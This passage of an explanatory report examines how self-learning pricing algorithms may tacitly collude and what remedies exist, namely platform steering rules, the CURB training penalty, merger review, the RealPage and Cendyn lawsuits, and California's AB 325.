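Suppose a marketplace in Harrington's example shows buyers only the cheaper seller, and this raises the profit from undercutting from 6 to 7. The critical discount factor for grim trigger then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That would deter some collusion, but patient sellers could still sustain the high price. They could also share the profits by taking turns as the cheaper seller.

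A stronger rule takes past prices into account and favours a seller that has already cut its price. A rival then can't retaliate as effectively, because matching the cut won't be enough to win back buyers. Johnson and colleagues show that steering can lower prices even when sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, large gains sometimes required the stronger rule, which disrupted the programs' turn-taking.

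Such rules make undercutting more profitable whatever the reason for the high price, so authorities don't need to identify a punishment. But a pricing program that has stopped trying new prices won't find the extra profit. The rules also reduce the number of products buyers see, and they can't help in markets that no platform controls, such as retail petrol.

### Training programs not to retaliate

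Sivachandran and Paleja's method, CURB, changes the learning program itself. It sorts the rival's prices from the last 500 periods into low and high, and measures how differently the program priced after each, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. It then deducts a proportional penalty from the program's profit. At a penalty weight of 0.2, a program whose prices after low and high rival prices never overlapped would lose a fifth of the monopoly profit in every period.

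Every 100 periods, the method also feeds the program five made-up experiences in which it undercuts its rivals and they don't respond. Without these, two programs might both learn to charge the monopoly price whatever happens, which would involve no retaliation and incur no penalty.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in 20 runs of the logit market and compared it with two platform rules adapted from Johnson and colleagues. They trained pricing programs under each rule, then moved them to an ordinary market without the rule. The results therefore don't show what the rules achieve while they are in force.

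| | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.81 | 1.82 | 88% |
| Trained where buyers see the cheaper seller | 1.45 | 1.72 | 7% |
| Trained where past prices also count | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4% |
| CURB, with a penalty weight of 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.3% |

CURB brought both prices to the competitive level of 1.473. Under the simpler platform rule, one seller's price was still well above that level, even though the profit gain was low. With three sellers, CURB needed a penalty weight of 0.5 to have nearly the same effect. It also substantially reduced collusion between programs that used neural networks.

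On their own, the made-up experiences had little effect, and the penalty reduced the profit gain only partly. When Sivachandran and Paleja trained programs with a stronger penalty and no made-up experiences, then forced one to cut its price, its rival didn't respond. The partial reduction in profit gain and the lack of response come from different penalty weights, but together they suggest that prices can stay above the competitive level even when programs no longer retaliate.

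Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that, at least with two firms, a strong enough penalty rules out any equilibrium that relies on punishment. The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices. It also doesn't explain the simulation results, because it requires a penalty weight of about 1 even in the most favourable case, and the highest weight they tried was 0.5.

They leave open whether CURB would help where no punishment is present. The penalty would not affect two programs without memory that had both settled on a high price by mistake. The made-up experiences might help, because a program can learn from them what it would earn by undercutting. The synchronous updates that led Asker and colleagues' programs to compete worked in much the same way. But whoever creates the made-up experiences has to know the demand function.

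In a real market, CURB could penalise two competing petrol stations for both passing on a fall in wholesale prices. Firms would also have no reason to install software that lowers their profits unless an authority required it.

### Merger review

The theory of punishment is already part of merger law, because an authority can block a merger that would make tacit collusion easier and does not have to prove an agreement.

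In 1999 the European Commission blocked Airtours, a British package-holiday company, from buying its rival First Choice. The merger would have reduced the number of large tour operators from four to three. For firms that sell identical products, such a reduction lowers the critical discount factor from 0.75 to 0.67. The Commission feared *collective dominance*, in which several independent firms together have the kind of market power that a single dominant firm would have.

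The EU's Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decision in *Airtours v Commission* (2002) and set three conditions for collective dominance through tacit coordination. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the common policy. Firms must have a lasting incentive not to depart from it, which requires a credible means of retaliation. And customers or outside competitors must not be able to undermine the result. These conditions follow the economic theory closely. The court required evidence of deterrents that would make departing not worthwhile, but not proof of a specific punishment of a given severity. It found that the Commission had proved none of the three conditions. In 2008 the European Court of Justice accepted similar criteria in a case about Sony and Bertelsmann's music businesses, but warned against checking them mechanically and in isolation.

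The American merger guidelines of 2023 similarly treat a market as more prone to coordination if firms can easily observe each other, or if rivals' likely responses would greatly reduce the reward for winning customers. They also mention that pricing algorithms can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe.

Merger review can't help when two competitors each install a learning program without merging. British authorities can also investigate a whole market without accusing any firm of breaking the law. In 2014 the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, used this power against tacit coordination among cement producers. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant and banned suppliers from sending customers general letters announcing price increases. Similar remedies could in principle apply to pricing software.

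### Shared software in the courts

Most American lawsuits over pricing algorithms concern competitors that use the same software. The best known is the Justice Department's 2024 suit against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Sivachandran and Paleja describe the case as one of pricing systems that learned to behave like a cartel. However, the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) focuses on landlords' competitively sensitive information and practices that aligned their prices.

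Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). ProPublica reports that the company must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases, and that a monitor will check compliance. The court approved the settlement in May 2026; MLex's headline calls the approval final, but its summary calls it preliminary. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that the judge also issued a final judgment against one of the landlords. These terms would not prevent two landlords' separate programs from learning to respond to each other's advertised rents.

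Two appeal courts have considered hotel software from another company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim by guests against hotels in Las Vegas. The guests argued on appeal that the hotels' separate licences for the software restrained competition, and the court disagreed. The guests were no longer arguing that the hotels had agreed with each other. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

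In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City alleged an agreement between the hotels. They say that each hotel continuously sent private data on its prices and occupancy to Cendyn's software, knowing that its competitors did the same, and accepted the recommended price 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026. It ruled only that the allegations were plausible, so the guests still have to prove them.

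The opinion shows how the theory of punishment can help defendants. The judges accepted that sellers in a concentrated market may hesitate to undercut each other, even without an agreement, because rivals would notice and do the same. They therefore looked for further evidence. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. Yet according to the guests, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges thought this supported an inference of collusion and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation". Economic theory partly supports this argument, because a bigger gain from undercutting makes tacit collusion harder to sustain, but hotels that were patient enough could still have colluded tacitly.

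The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the courts decided different questions. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the second as the first appeals court ruling to directly address what guests must allege when they claim that competitors colluded through a shared supplier. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several lower courts have dismissed similar claims. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive only if plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled private data.

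Economic evidence might also help to show an agreement. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, models a software company that sells the same pricing algorithm to competitors. The average price that users of the software charge should rise with the share of firms using it if the firms coordinated their decisions to buy it, but not if they decided independently. The German petrol stations fit the pattern expected from coordination, since margins rose only where every station in a small market adopted the software. But programs that had learned to punish each other could produce the same pattern without any agreement, so the test can't distinguish this from an agreement by itself.

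### California's law and the federal guidelines

California has gone further with a statute, AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also removes the need for plaintiffs under the state's main antitrust statute to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

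The last change makes it easier to start a case, but the plaintiff still has to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win. Two sellers that each develop their own learning program don't have a common algorithm. Two sellers that use the same language model and give it each other's prices might have one, but that alone would not break the law.

Federal guidance on collaboration between competitors is unsettled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The Justice Department named algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the possible subjects. The agencies were still working on the update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new guidance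 should cover. Several wanted clearer rules on competitors who share data through the same software supplier.

None of these cases is based on separate programs that learned by themselves to punish price cuts. Harrington wrote in January 2024 that researchers had not yet documented learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level in an actual market. If someone brought such a case under the Sherman Act, evidence that each program kept its price high because the other would retaliate could help the defence by explaining the high prices without an agreement.
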